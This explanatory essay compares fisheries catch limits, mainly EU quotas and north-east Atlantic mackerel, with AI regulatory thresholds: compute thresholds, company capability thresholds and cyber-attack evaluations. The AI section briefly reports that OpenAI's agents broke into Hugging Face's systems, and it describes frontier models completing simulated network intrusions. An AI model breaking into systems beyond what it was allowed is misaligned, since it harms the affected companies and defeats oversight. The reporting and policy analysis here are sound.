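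In the European Union, fisheries ministers meet each December to set TACs, after ICES publishes its scientific advice. *Landing the Blame* (Carpenter et al., 2016) found that from 2001 to 2015 ministers set about seven in ten TACs above the advice, and the average excess was 20 percent. The fisheries scientist Philippe Cury told The Pew Charitable Trusts, in *EU Continues to Set Flawed Fishing Limits* (2018), that ministers were still often ignoring the science five years after the reform.

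Some of that excess has a practical explanation. Cod, haddock and whiting are caught in the same nets, so a zero quota for one depleted species could close a fishery for several healthy ones. A minister who allows some cod to be caught for that reason is making a choice that the single-stock advice doesn't cover. Even so, the maximum-yield target now shapes the proposals ministers vote on. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed 2027 catch limits for 11 stocks and set six of them in line with maximum sustainable yield, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU proposes sharp reductions in catches for vulnerable fish stocks by 2027* (2026).

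### Mackerel in 2025 and 2026

The countries that fish north-east Atlantic mackerel accept ICES as their scientific adviser but still catch far more than it recommends.

The dispute over mackerel quotas began after the fish followed cooler water north in the early 2000s into the Icelandic zone, where people had hardly seen them before. Iceland caught 363 tonnes in 2005 and 112,286 in 2008. The Faroe Islands caught 14,062 tonnes in 2009 and 122,050 in 2011. The established mackerel countries did not want to reduce their shares to make room. From 2010 each party declared the quota it thought it deserved, and by 2025 catches had exceeded scientific advice by an average of 39 percent, according to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025).

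| Year | ICES advice (tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 550,948 | 998,000 | 1,023,779 |
| 2021 | 852,284 | 1,199,103 | 1,082,656 |
| 2023 | 782,066 | 1,188,265 | 1,056,526 |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 990,582 | 897,701 |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | 755,143 (forecast) |

In most of these years no fleet had broken a legal limit, since each more or less kept to its own government's quota. The advice for 2010 had already come from a *harvest control rule*, a formula agreed in advance that turns an estimate of stock size into a permitted catch or fishing rate. The rule gave a total for the whole stock but did not specify how to divide it.

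The advice itself also changed substantially. ICES first recommended 318,000 tonnes for 2019, then raised this to 770,358 the following spring after re-examining how its model used data from tagged fish. A minister who had cut the quota to 318,000 tonnes would have had to justify that decision at home.

In September 2025 ICES estimated the spawning stock at 2.74 million tonnes and advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes for 2026, which was 70 percent below its previous advice and 77 percent below the expected catch for 2025. In December, four of the six coastal states, the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands, agreed on a TAC of 299,010 tonnes instead. That is 71 percent above the advice, but the four had not made the figure up. It appears in ICES's own table of alternatives, as the result of the harvest control rule that ICES normally uses:

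fishing rate = *F*<sub>MSY</sub> × stock size / trigger size

When the stock is below a trigger size, here 4.12 million tonnes, the rule reduces the fishing rate in proportion to the stock's size. With an *F*<sub>MSY</sub> of 0.191 and a stock of 2.74 million tonnes, the rate is 0.191 × 2.74 / 4.12 = 0.127, which ICES translated into a catch of 299,010 tonnes. But the stock had also fallen below a second threshold of 3.07 million tonnes, the smallest stock that had produced plenty of young in the past. Below that threshold, ICES instead advises the catch that gives the stock an even chance of getting back above it, which in this case was 174,357 tonnes.

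The Faroese government announced that the quota followed ICES's "Fmsy principle". WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* found the phrase striking. The quota followed the principle only up to the point where doing so became expensive.

ICES's forecasts suggest that the higher figure was a moderate risk. It would leave the spawning stock about 3 percent smaller in 2027 than the advised catch would, and raise the chance that the stock would be below the line from 50 to 57 percent. Stopping all fishing would have lowered that chance only to 39 percent. If the fleets had together kept within 299,010 tonnes, the four governments could have defended their choice as a reasonable trade-off between fish and jobs.

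The UK, Norway, the Faroes and Iceland could not ensure that the total catch stayed within the agreed 299,010 tonnes, because the other parties had not signed. The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) gives net shares of 30.55 percent for the UK, 26.40 for Norway, 12.00 for the Faroes and 10.50 for Iceland. Together these make 79.45 percent, or about 237,600 tonnes, which is 36 percent more than ICES advised for all parties combined. Russia then set a quota of 67,548 tonnes, which took the total past 299,010 tonnes even without any catch by the EU or Greenland.

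The European Commission complained that the four parties had made the deal without consulting it, The Brussels Times reported in *EU angry over Atlantic mackerel fishing quotas set without it*. EU ministers had set a provisional 70 percent cut for the first half of 2026, which fell hardest on Ireland, according to WeAreAquaculture's *European fisheries ministers strike deal on 2026 catch limits*. The EU fishing industry's associations argued in Europêche's *Four-party mackerel agreement sidelines EU, rewards overfishing and creates unlevel playing field* (2025) that their boats were now following the headline advice while their competitors were not. The associations had good commercial reasons to demand that their competitors follow the scientific advice too.

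Only Russia faced coercion. In August 2026 the commission that regulates fishing in international waters of the north-east Atlantic capped Russia's mackerel catch there at 1,495 tonnes. It also barred other members' vessels from supplying fuel to, or taking fish from, boats that carried mackerel above the cap. The Brussels Times reported these measures in *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026).

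In September 2026, ICES put the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes and advised a catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027, double its previous advice. *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l'Atlantique* (2026), an AFP report in Lecourrier.vn, noted that this was still 11 percent below the expected catch for 2026. That implies an expected catch of about 397,000 tonnes, more than twice what ICES had advised for that year and a third more than the four-party TAC.

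In *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026), Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish mackerel industry group, says the improvement "vindicates" the states' decision on the 2026 TAC. The case for that is weak, because the estimate rose largely on account of fish that had hatched before the four governments met. There were twice as many fish over two years old as ICES had expected. ICES had warned in 2025 that its forecast relied heavily on assumptions about young fish, and the governments were lucky that the forecast was too low rather than too high. Youen Vermard, of the French marine institute Ifremer, told AFP that the stock was no longer considered collapsed but was still overexploited. The stock had been nearly 13 million tonnes in 2014.

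The advised catch also doubled because the new stock estimate is just above the 3.07-million-tonne line. *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, explains that this has a large effect on the advice. The estimated stock grew by 17 percent and the advised catch by 102 percent. If ICES had applied its proportional rule on both sides of the line, the advised catch would have risen by 18 percent, from 299,010 tonnes to about 352,938. Fishing companies can hardly plan around a limit that falls by 70 percent and then doubles, so they have a reasonable complaint about the rule.

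Mackerel is an extreme case of a common problem. Catches of Atlantic yellowfin tuna have exceeded the TAC in each of the past 12 years, and in November 2026 the countries concerned again failed to agree on shares (Bylett 2026, *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation*). Norway and Russia, by contrast, settled long ago how to divide the cod in the Barents Sea. In October 2026, despite the war in Ukraine, they agreed on a 2027 cod quota of 325,000 tonnes and extended their management rules for cod and haddock (Sedova 2026, *Россия и Норвегия определились с общим объемом квот на 2027 год*).

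### Testing a rule before anyone depends on it

One remedy is to agree on the harvest control rule instead of arguing about each year's quota. Scientists can test the rule on a computer model of a fish stock whose true size they know. The model generates survey data as patchy and inaccurate as real data, and the rule sets a catch from those data alone. The model then subtracts the catch from the stock, advances a year and repeats the process for decades. Scientists run this simulation hundreds of times with different assumptions about how the fish breed. A rule that keeps the stock healthy even when the assumptions behind it are wrong is better than one that works very well only when they are right.

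The whaling commission's scientists did this first on a large scale. In the 1970s the commission had adopted a procedure that set catch limits at 90 percent of the maximum sustainable yield and protected any stock well below the size that would produce it. The scientists could seldom agree on what that yield was, so the procedure gave them a new number to fight over every year. After the commission voted in 1982 for a moratorium on commercial whaling, they developed the *Revised Management Procedure*. It needs only the history of catches and regular counts of whales from ships. In outline, its formula is

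catch limit = 3 × *m* × (*D* − 0.54) × *P*

where *P* is the number of whales, *D* is that number as a share of the unhunted population, and *m* measures how fast the whales breed. Below 54 percent of the unhunted population the limit is zero. Take a population that would number 100,000 without hunting and an *m* of 0.02. At 72,000 whales the limit is 3 × 0.02 × 0.18 × 72,000 = 778 a year, and at 60,000 it is only 216. The procedure also calculates the limit for the whole range of values that fit the data and picks one slightly below the middle. Poor data spread the range out and usually lower the limit, so whalers who want a bigger quota have a reason to pay for better surveys.

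Five groups of scientists submitted competing procedures, and the commission's scientific committee tested them in simulations of a century of whaling. In some runs the surveys counted 50% too many whales, and in others the whalers had hidden half of their past catches. The winning procedure was probably the best-tested limit anyone had devised for a wild animal. The committee's chair resigned in 1993, frustrated by the delay in accepting it. The commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial quota. Members first wanted an inspection system, which they couldn't agree on, and many opposed any commercial whaling, a disagreement the procedure couldn't resolve.

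The mackerel countries are now trying the same approach. In their four-party deal, they asked ICES to test rules with trigger stock sizes from three to six million tonnes, with and without a cap on yearly changes in the TAC. The cap would limit cuts to 20 percent and increases to 25 percent while the stock is above the trigger. They also asked ICES to simulate catches consistently 10, 20 or 30 percent above its advice, though the average excess since 2010 has been more than 30 percent.

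In June 2026 the four and Greenland went further and asked ICES to simulate rules with a minimum fishing rate, so that the permitted catch would never fall to zero even if the stock was below safe limits. Their stated reason, given in ICES's *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules* (2026), was to balance "socio-economic considerations" with the recovery of the stock. The five countries offered to supply experts to run the simulations, and ICES's own groups were to review them. ICES kept its headline advice separate because the EU had not joined the request. The countries have to choose a rule before they know what catch it will give them in 2030, and the simulations show everyone how the minimum rate would affect the stock. This weakens the objection, which cynics could raise, that the countries were only looking for a more lenient number.

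The United States responded with the 2006 amendments, which let a regional council dispute its scientific committee's recommendation but not set a catch limit above it. Most of the new annual limits were in place by 2011. By the end of 2023, the US fisheries agency counted 50 stocks as rebuilt since 2000 and, excluding stocks whose condition was unknown, found 94 percent free from overfishing. The 1996 rebuilding rules deserve part of the credit for these results.

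### Whether the fish came back

The widest evidence comes from *Effective Fisheries Management Instrumental in Improving Fish Stock Status* (Hilborn and colleagues, 2020), which uses assessments of stocks that supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks shrank until the 1990s and then grew, and by the latest years assessed they were near the size that would produce the maximum sustainable yield. Stocks did better where countries managed fishing more intensively. In regions with little management, fishing rates were about three times as high, and stocks were about half as large relative to the sizes managers aim for.

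That is a correlation, and rich countries differ from poor ones in other ways, such as being able to pay fishers to stay in port and to import the fish they no longer catch. The half of the catch without good assessments comes largely from places where Hilborn and colleagues had to rely on rougher estimates. Edgar and colleagues later found that assessments like the ones Hilborn's team did have were too optimistic, though the average bias wouldn't erase a recovery as large as the one Hilborn's team reported. The timing is harder to dismiss, because many stocks began to grow after governments cut fishing.

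In its 2025 review, FAO classed 35.5 percent of 2,570 stocks worldwide as overfished, compared with about 10 percent in 1974. The review covers far more stocks than earlier ones did, so the small improvement on the 37.7 percent in FAO's 2024 report may only reflect the new method. Larger stocks are in better shape, and about 77 percent of landings came from stocks that FAO considered sustainably fished.

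The share of overfished stocks varies much more between regions than it has over time. FAO classed about 7 percent of stocks as overfished in the north-east Pacific, where the US and Canadian fleets work under strict catch limits, and about 65 percent in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. Maximum sustainable yield is the official goal in EU waters there too, but governments have set TACs for only a few species and have relied mainly on limiting boats, days at sea and mesh sizes.

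## Training compute as a threshold for AI rules

A company that trains an AI model can work out fairly precisely how much arithmetic the training took, whereas nobody can count the fish in the sea. Lawmakers have relied mostly on this total, the model's *training compute*, to decide which models need special rules. A *compute threshold* is the number of FLOPs, or single arithmetic steps, at which a legal rule starts to apply. The two main thresholds in law are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOPs (1 followed by 25 and 26 zeros).

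### Counting the arithmetic

Engineers call a model's internal settings *parameters* and the pieces of text it reads *tokens*. To predict one token, a model typically uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOPs. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about 4 more. This gives a rule of thumb for pretraining:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

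Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so its training compute was 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, only that fraction goes into the formula.

Someone who doesn't know a model's size can estimate its training compute from the hardware instead. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. A company that ran 32,000 of these chips for three months would perform about 10²⁶ operations. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost around $140 million.

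Neither formula specifies which computation should count. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, found no agreed standard. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run and leave out test runs and later stages such as reinforcement learning. The EU's AI Act counts every activity meant to improve a model before its release, including generating artificial training data. California's definition, reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, counts the original run and any later reinforcement learning or other material modification. Whether a model exceeds a threshold could therefore depend on the counting method.

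### Why lawmakers chose it

A developer has to budget for chips before a training run starts, so it can tell in advance whether the run will cross a compute threshold, but it can't test the model's abilities until the model exists. The threshold also applies equally to every firm, and a run above it costs so much that universities and most small companies stay below it.

A compute threshold is useful only if compute is related to what a model can do. Researchers have found *scaling laws*, equations in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises. Practical abilities improve less regularly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 model could hardly do arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOPs. Compute therefore predicts error better than it predicts abilities, and the harm a model could do depends on its abilities.

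Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a paper from an AI developer that competes with much larger ones, argues that even the link between compute and abilities is loose. One of its examples is Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters but does worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. The example exaggerates the point because Llama was trained on far more text. By the formula above, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and Llama about 7 × 10²³, so the better model was 22 times smaller but used about a fifth of the compute. Still, the two models were released only seven months apart, and a fivefold drop in that time is a problem for a threshold that is supposed to last for years.

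### What happens above the threshold

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOPs, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to tell the federal government about the training and share the results of safety tests |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | The EU presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
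| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | The developer must publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents. If its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, it must also publish a safety framework |

New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same themes as California's, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 also used the 10²⁶ threshold.

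None of these rules forbids anyone to train a larger model. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ can try to rebut the European presumption by arguing that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission decides, and it can also designate a model below the threshold. The threshold therefore mostly determines who bears the burden of proof. The EU puts it on the developer that wants to avoid the extra rules, whereas the Rome agreement of 1955 put it on the country that wanted to restrict fishing.

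### Where the figures came from

Officials set both figures near the size of the largest training runs of the time. According to Cohere's summary of their reasoning, the thresholds approximate the compute used to train the most advanced models, and the capabilities of anything larger "are not yet well enough understood". Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. The European threshold was about half that estimate, and the American threshold was about five times the estimate.

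This is a reason to look closely at larger models, but it doesn't show that danger starts at either figure. No study appears to have tied 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOPs to a level of harm, and nobody could explain what would go wrong at 1.1 × 10²⁶ that wouldn't at 10²⁶. Compute is a proxy for danger, and lawmakers picked round powers of ten. Cohere contrasts these compute thresholds with the one doctors use for low birth weight, where good evidence links the measurement to harm.

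A threshold's weak basis matters less when it triggers further scrutiny than when it sets a ceiling. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute only as a filter to select models for further scrutiny, and having some way to update the filter. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some tests and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because the developer may then not have to test it or tell anyone about it.

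### How efficiency moves a fixed threshold

Better data, training methods and model designs keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance. Research cited in the same article estimates that these improvements have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in 30 months, so a model that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOPs in October 2023, when the US order came out, would have needed only 10²⁵ by April 2026. The estimate is a few years old, so the true figure may well be lower. A fixed threshold that was right when it was set can therefore be wrong a few years later, as can a fixed catch quota for a stock whose growth rate is changing.

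The threshold also covers more companies over time. The compute used for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, and companies well behind the leaders are using more too. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, warned that this could widen the reach of SB 53. A fixed number can also miss an efficient model with advanced abilities and cover an inefficient one without them. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is well above the European threshold but was weak by late 2026.

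California's legislators anticipated some of these problems. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power and excluded models below the compute threshold. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, and must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Only the legislature can change the threshold, whereas the European Commission can amend its own without a new act.

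The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already pointed out that the California law would miss the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because their training compute fell below 10²⁶ operations. Yet tests by a US government centre had found these models far easier to hijack than similar American ones.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, some of them considerably less. The models below that figure included some that had advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN noted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), so it is close to the total under California's definition.

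Some of the most capable models in the world are therefore not "frontier models" under California law. Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, so outsiders can't tell which. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN's post, thought the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, were probably trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Developers usually keep these figures secret from competitors, and outsiders had guessed too high. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, and now thinks that several of them were below 10²⁶. An inspector with access to a developer's records may be able to verify compute easily, but so far the public has depended on what companies choose to reveal. According to an earlier statement quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explained that its Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions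 of dollars, though future models would be much bigger.

McCandlish concluded that compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than people outside the company had expected, because much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. As AI systems do more of the algorithm research, their abilities could improve faster even if training runs hardly grow. McCandlish still considers compute fundamental to AI development, but wants regulators to also look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

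McCandlish also blamed the 10²⁶ threshold for a gap in SB 53, California's AI safety law. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. They may have meant the type of incident rather than the compute, since SB 53 requires reports mainly when someone is killed or injured or when there are signs of a catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the law, called the omission a mistake (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI did notify the EU, where the incident was reportable under the AI Act (Herbosch 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*).

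### The dispute over 10²⁵

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the 10²⁶ threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers. By October, a bill that Anthropic had written using that figure was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, wrote in a post that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

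Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, in remarks covered by EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He argued that the proposed threshold is a hundred times too low for rules meant for the frontier, because leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOPs to train. He also argued that it would give rich developers an advantage, because they could absorb its costs more easily than small ones.

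McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakened the first half of this argument. If some frontier models took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold of 10²⁵. On the nine-month estimate, 10²⁵ FLOPs can now train a model at least as capable as 10²⁶ could in 2023, so the proposal roughly restores the level of the original American threshold. McCandlish also expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, which would leave more of its models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOPs.

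Sacks is more convincing about who could cross the threshold. On the same assumptions as before, a run of 10²⁵ FLOPs takes 3,200 H100s three months and costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. Lawmakers could exempt startups with a revenue test, like the one California uses for safety frameworks, and Anthropic's proposal also targets large developers. But smaller companies above California's compute threshold still have to report incidents and publish some information. How much a federal law would burden startups depends on what it requires of them, and moving the threshold is a crude way to control that burden.

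California may come to rely less on the threshold. In November 2026 the state recommended baseline safety standards that all AI companies would have to follow, and a power to cap AI systems' work on designing their own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### A treaty that would ban large training runs

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superhuman AI, want governments to enforce a limit on training compute. In November 2025 they published a draft international agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOPs. It would also ban further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOPs. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOPs and let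 inspectors monitor them. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as much compute as the 10²⁴ cap would permit.

Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much compute it takes to make a dangerous model, so they set the cap far below what leading developers use, much as Pauly and Froese want fleets to stay below *F*<sub>MSY</sub>. Fishery scientists, though, can estimate what fleets lose by keeping this margin and how much risk it removes. Nobody can yet make these estimates for a cap of 10²⁴, so a government that thinks 10²⁵ is safe enough cannot check that view by calculation.

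The draft also bans research into more efficient training, because a tenfold gain in efficiency would use up a tenfold safety margin. Enforcement depends on tracking chips, and the draft would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOPs. A hidden cluster of 80 could do it in one year, which would make the inspectors' job harder.

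The news from Anthropic makes such agreements look harder to enforce. A commenter, backslashN, considered it bad news for most proposals that rely on verifying compute. One of these, Plan A, would publish algorithmic advances and monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. If a frontier model takes less compute than the planners assumed, a smaller secret cluster is enough to build one. Another commenter concluded that a pause under Plan A could not last as long as hoped.

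Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. Suppose Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, and methods developed since then have cut the requirement to a third. Both figures are guesses, but if they are right, a secret project would still need 10²⁶ FLOPs to match Fable 5.0. That would take 32,000 H100s running for three months, which would be hard to hide. After another tenfold gain in efficiency, 3,200 H100s would be enough.

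## Capability and risk thresholds for AI models

Lawmakers chose training compute partly because nobody can test a model's abilities until it has been trained. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards, or may not develop the model further or release it. A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood and size of the harm itself. For example, a government might accept no more than a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people.

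A model can cross one of these thresholds without crossing the other. A model that can break into a company's network unaided has that ability whether it runs on one locked server or anyone can download it. The risk is much greater in the second case, because more people can use the model for crime. Risk also depends on how well their targets defend themselves. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk, which makes them more useful to regulators. It adds that a risk threshold can help set a capability threshold. Regulators would decide how much harm to tolerate, then work out what level of ability would cause it.

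A limit derived that way would be a full technical anchor. Tests would measure the ability, a risk model would link it to harm, and the tolerable level of harm would determine the limit.

### What the companies have committed to

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds that three leading developers published between April 2025 and April 2026.

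| Company | Cyberattacks | Weapons made by people with little expertise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High" level) | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | The same scale of harm, through help to "low to medium resourced actors" |
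| Anthropic | None | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons |

OpenAI defines its cyberattack threshold by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its own by the harm that would follow, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic put off defining a cyber threshold in an earlier version of its policy and dropped the category in February 2026.

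The gap mattered two months later, when OpenAI classed its GPT-5.5 model as High and added safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 in a simulated network attack. However, no threshold in Anthropic's policy required a response.

None of the thresholds in the table contains a number, so the company has to judge what counts as "significantly" or "severe". When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it was hard to be confident whether the model passed the weapons threshold in the table. It also conceded that "many models already" crossed a higher threshold, for novel weapons, if the wording was taken at face value. It considered that reading too literal and expected to change the wording.

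By August it had done so, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the new version depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He expects any leading developer whose model crosses a threshold without causing harm to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

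Anthropic may have been right that the old wording covered harmless models. But engineers who raise a speed limit because half the drivers exceed it can also say that the old limit was too strict. When a company changes a threshold it has crossed, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or loosening the limit because it was exceeded.

Company thresholds can still have consequences. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity (X-Risk Daily, *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026). Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Mowshowitz's *AI #181* (2026) noted that Astra was still on track for a wide release. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided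 what to pause.

### A common minimum

Anterola and colleagues want minimum thresholds that apply to every company, with a shared test that outsiders can check. A company could adopt a stricter threshold but not a looser one. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, their method starts from expected harm:

expected harm per year = number of attacks × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

They calculate this for each type of attack with and without AI, add up the differences, and multiply the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers and less than 1 for restricted access. It can be more than 1 if the model is free to download, because users can remove the safeguards.

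For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion. They compare that with $1 billion, one of the levels of damage at which California's SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic. To stay below that level, a developer would have to restrict access until the added harm was about 1.5 percent of what public access would cause.

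The calculation has the form of an anchor, but most of its inputs are guesses, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. The $500 billion could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figure in SB 53 applies to a single incident, whereas 73 percent of the calculated harm comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, mostly in small amounts. The calculation also ignores the help that AI gives defenders. Anterola and colleagues reply that even if defenders cancelled out all of that routine crime, $18 billion would remain. That answers the objection about defenders, but the $18 billion is also the product of several other guesses.

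The proposed minimum comes from the test that AISI gave Mythos Preview and does not depend on anything discussed above. The test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, in which each model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with a tenth of the budget) | 0 of 10 |
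| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Under the proposal, a developer must strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of completed attacks is distinguishable from zero. Higher levels would apply to models that find unknown software flaws on their own or break into well-defended targets. Anterola and colleagues chose zero partly because they would have had to justify any other rate, such as 5 percent. The threshold therefore rests as much on zero being an obvious place to draw the line as on evidence, though going from no completed attacks to some is a real change.

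The number of attempts also matters more than the proposal suggests. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, which is meant to stop one lucky run from deciding the result. But a single success is always enough to meet this requirement, because a model that has succeeded once can't have a success rate of zero. A model that completes the attack 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 99 percent chance in 100. Anterola and colleagues want testers to fix the number of attempts in advance, and whoever chooses that number will largely determine how strict the threshold is.

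For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any minimum. They divided an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and multiplied the chances of success at each. Language models help most with the stages that depend on information, and less with those that require laboratory skill or materials.

Suppose a novice has a 20 percent chance of getting the planning right and then a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the remaining stages. A model that guarantees that the planning succeeds raises the overall chance from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 10,000. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many people would try and how many would die, and Anterola and colleagues estimate neither. Most existing tests cover the informational stages. There are no agreed tests for preparing and delivering a weapon, the stages with the gravest potential consequences.

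For AI that automates AI research, the proposed minimum is based on a break in the trend of AI progress rather than expected harm.

### One scale for many tests

A *capability index* combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, so a threshold need not depend on a single test. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* on the same scale, and assumes that

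expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

where *a* measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. If *a* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 percent, and a model one unit below it 27 percent. Epoch finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the available scores together.

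The method can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose model B scores 73 percent on an easy benchmark and 27 percent on a hard one, and *a* is 1 for both benchmarks. The easy benchmark's difficulty is then one unit below B's capability, and the hard one's is one unit above it. If an older model, A, scores 50 percent on the easy benchmark and a newer one, C, scores 50 percent on the hard one, C is two units more capable than A.

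The objection is that these units don't measure anything in particular. The formula would predict the same scores if Epoch added 100 to every capability and every difficulty, so somebody has to choose where to put zero, as well as how large a unit is. Epoch originally did this by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. On that scale, a limit 10 percent above GPT-5 would be 165, which is 15 points higher. If Epoch had given the same two models scores of 30 and 50, the points would be the same size, but a limit 10 percent above GPT-5 would be 55, only 5 points higher. Catch limits in tonnes don't have this problem, because zero tonnes means no fish.

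Even the claim that two gaps between scores are equal depends on the shape of the curve Epoch assumed. Fishery models also assume a curve, but Schaefer's predicts a catch that a fleet can weigh. The index predicts only more benchmark scores, and someone would still have to show how much harm a model with a score of 165 can do.

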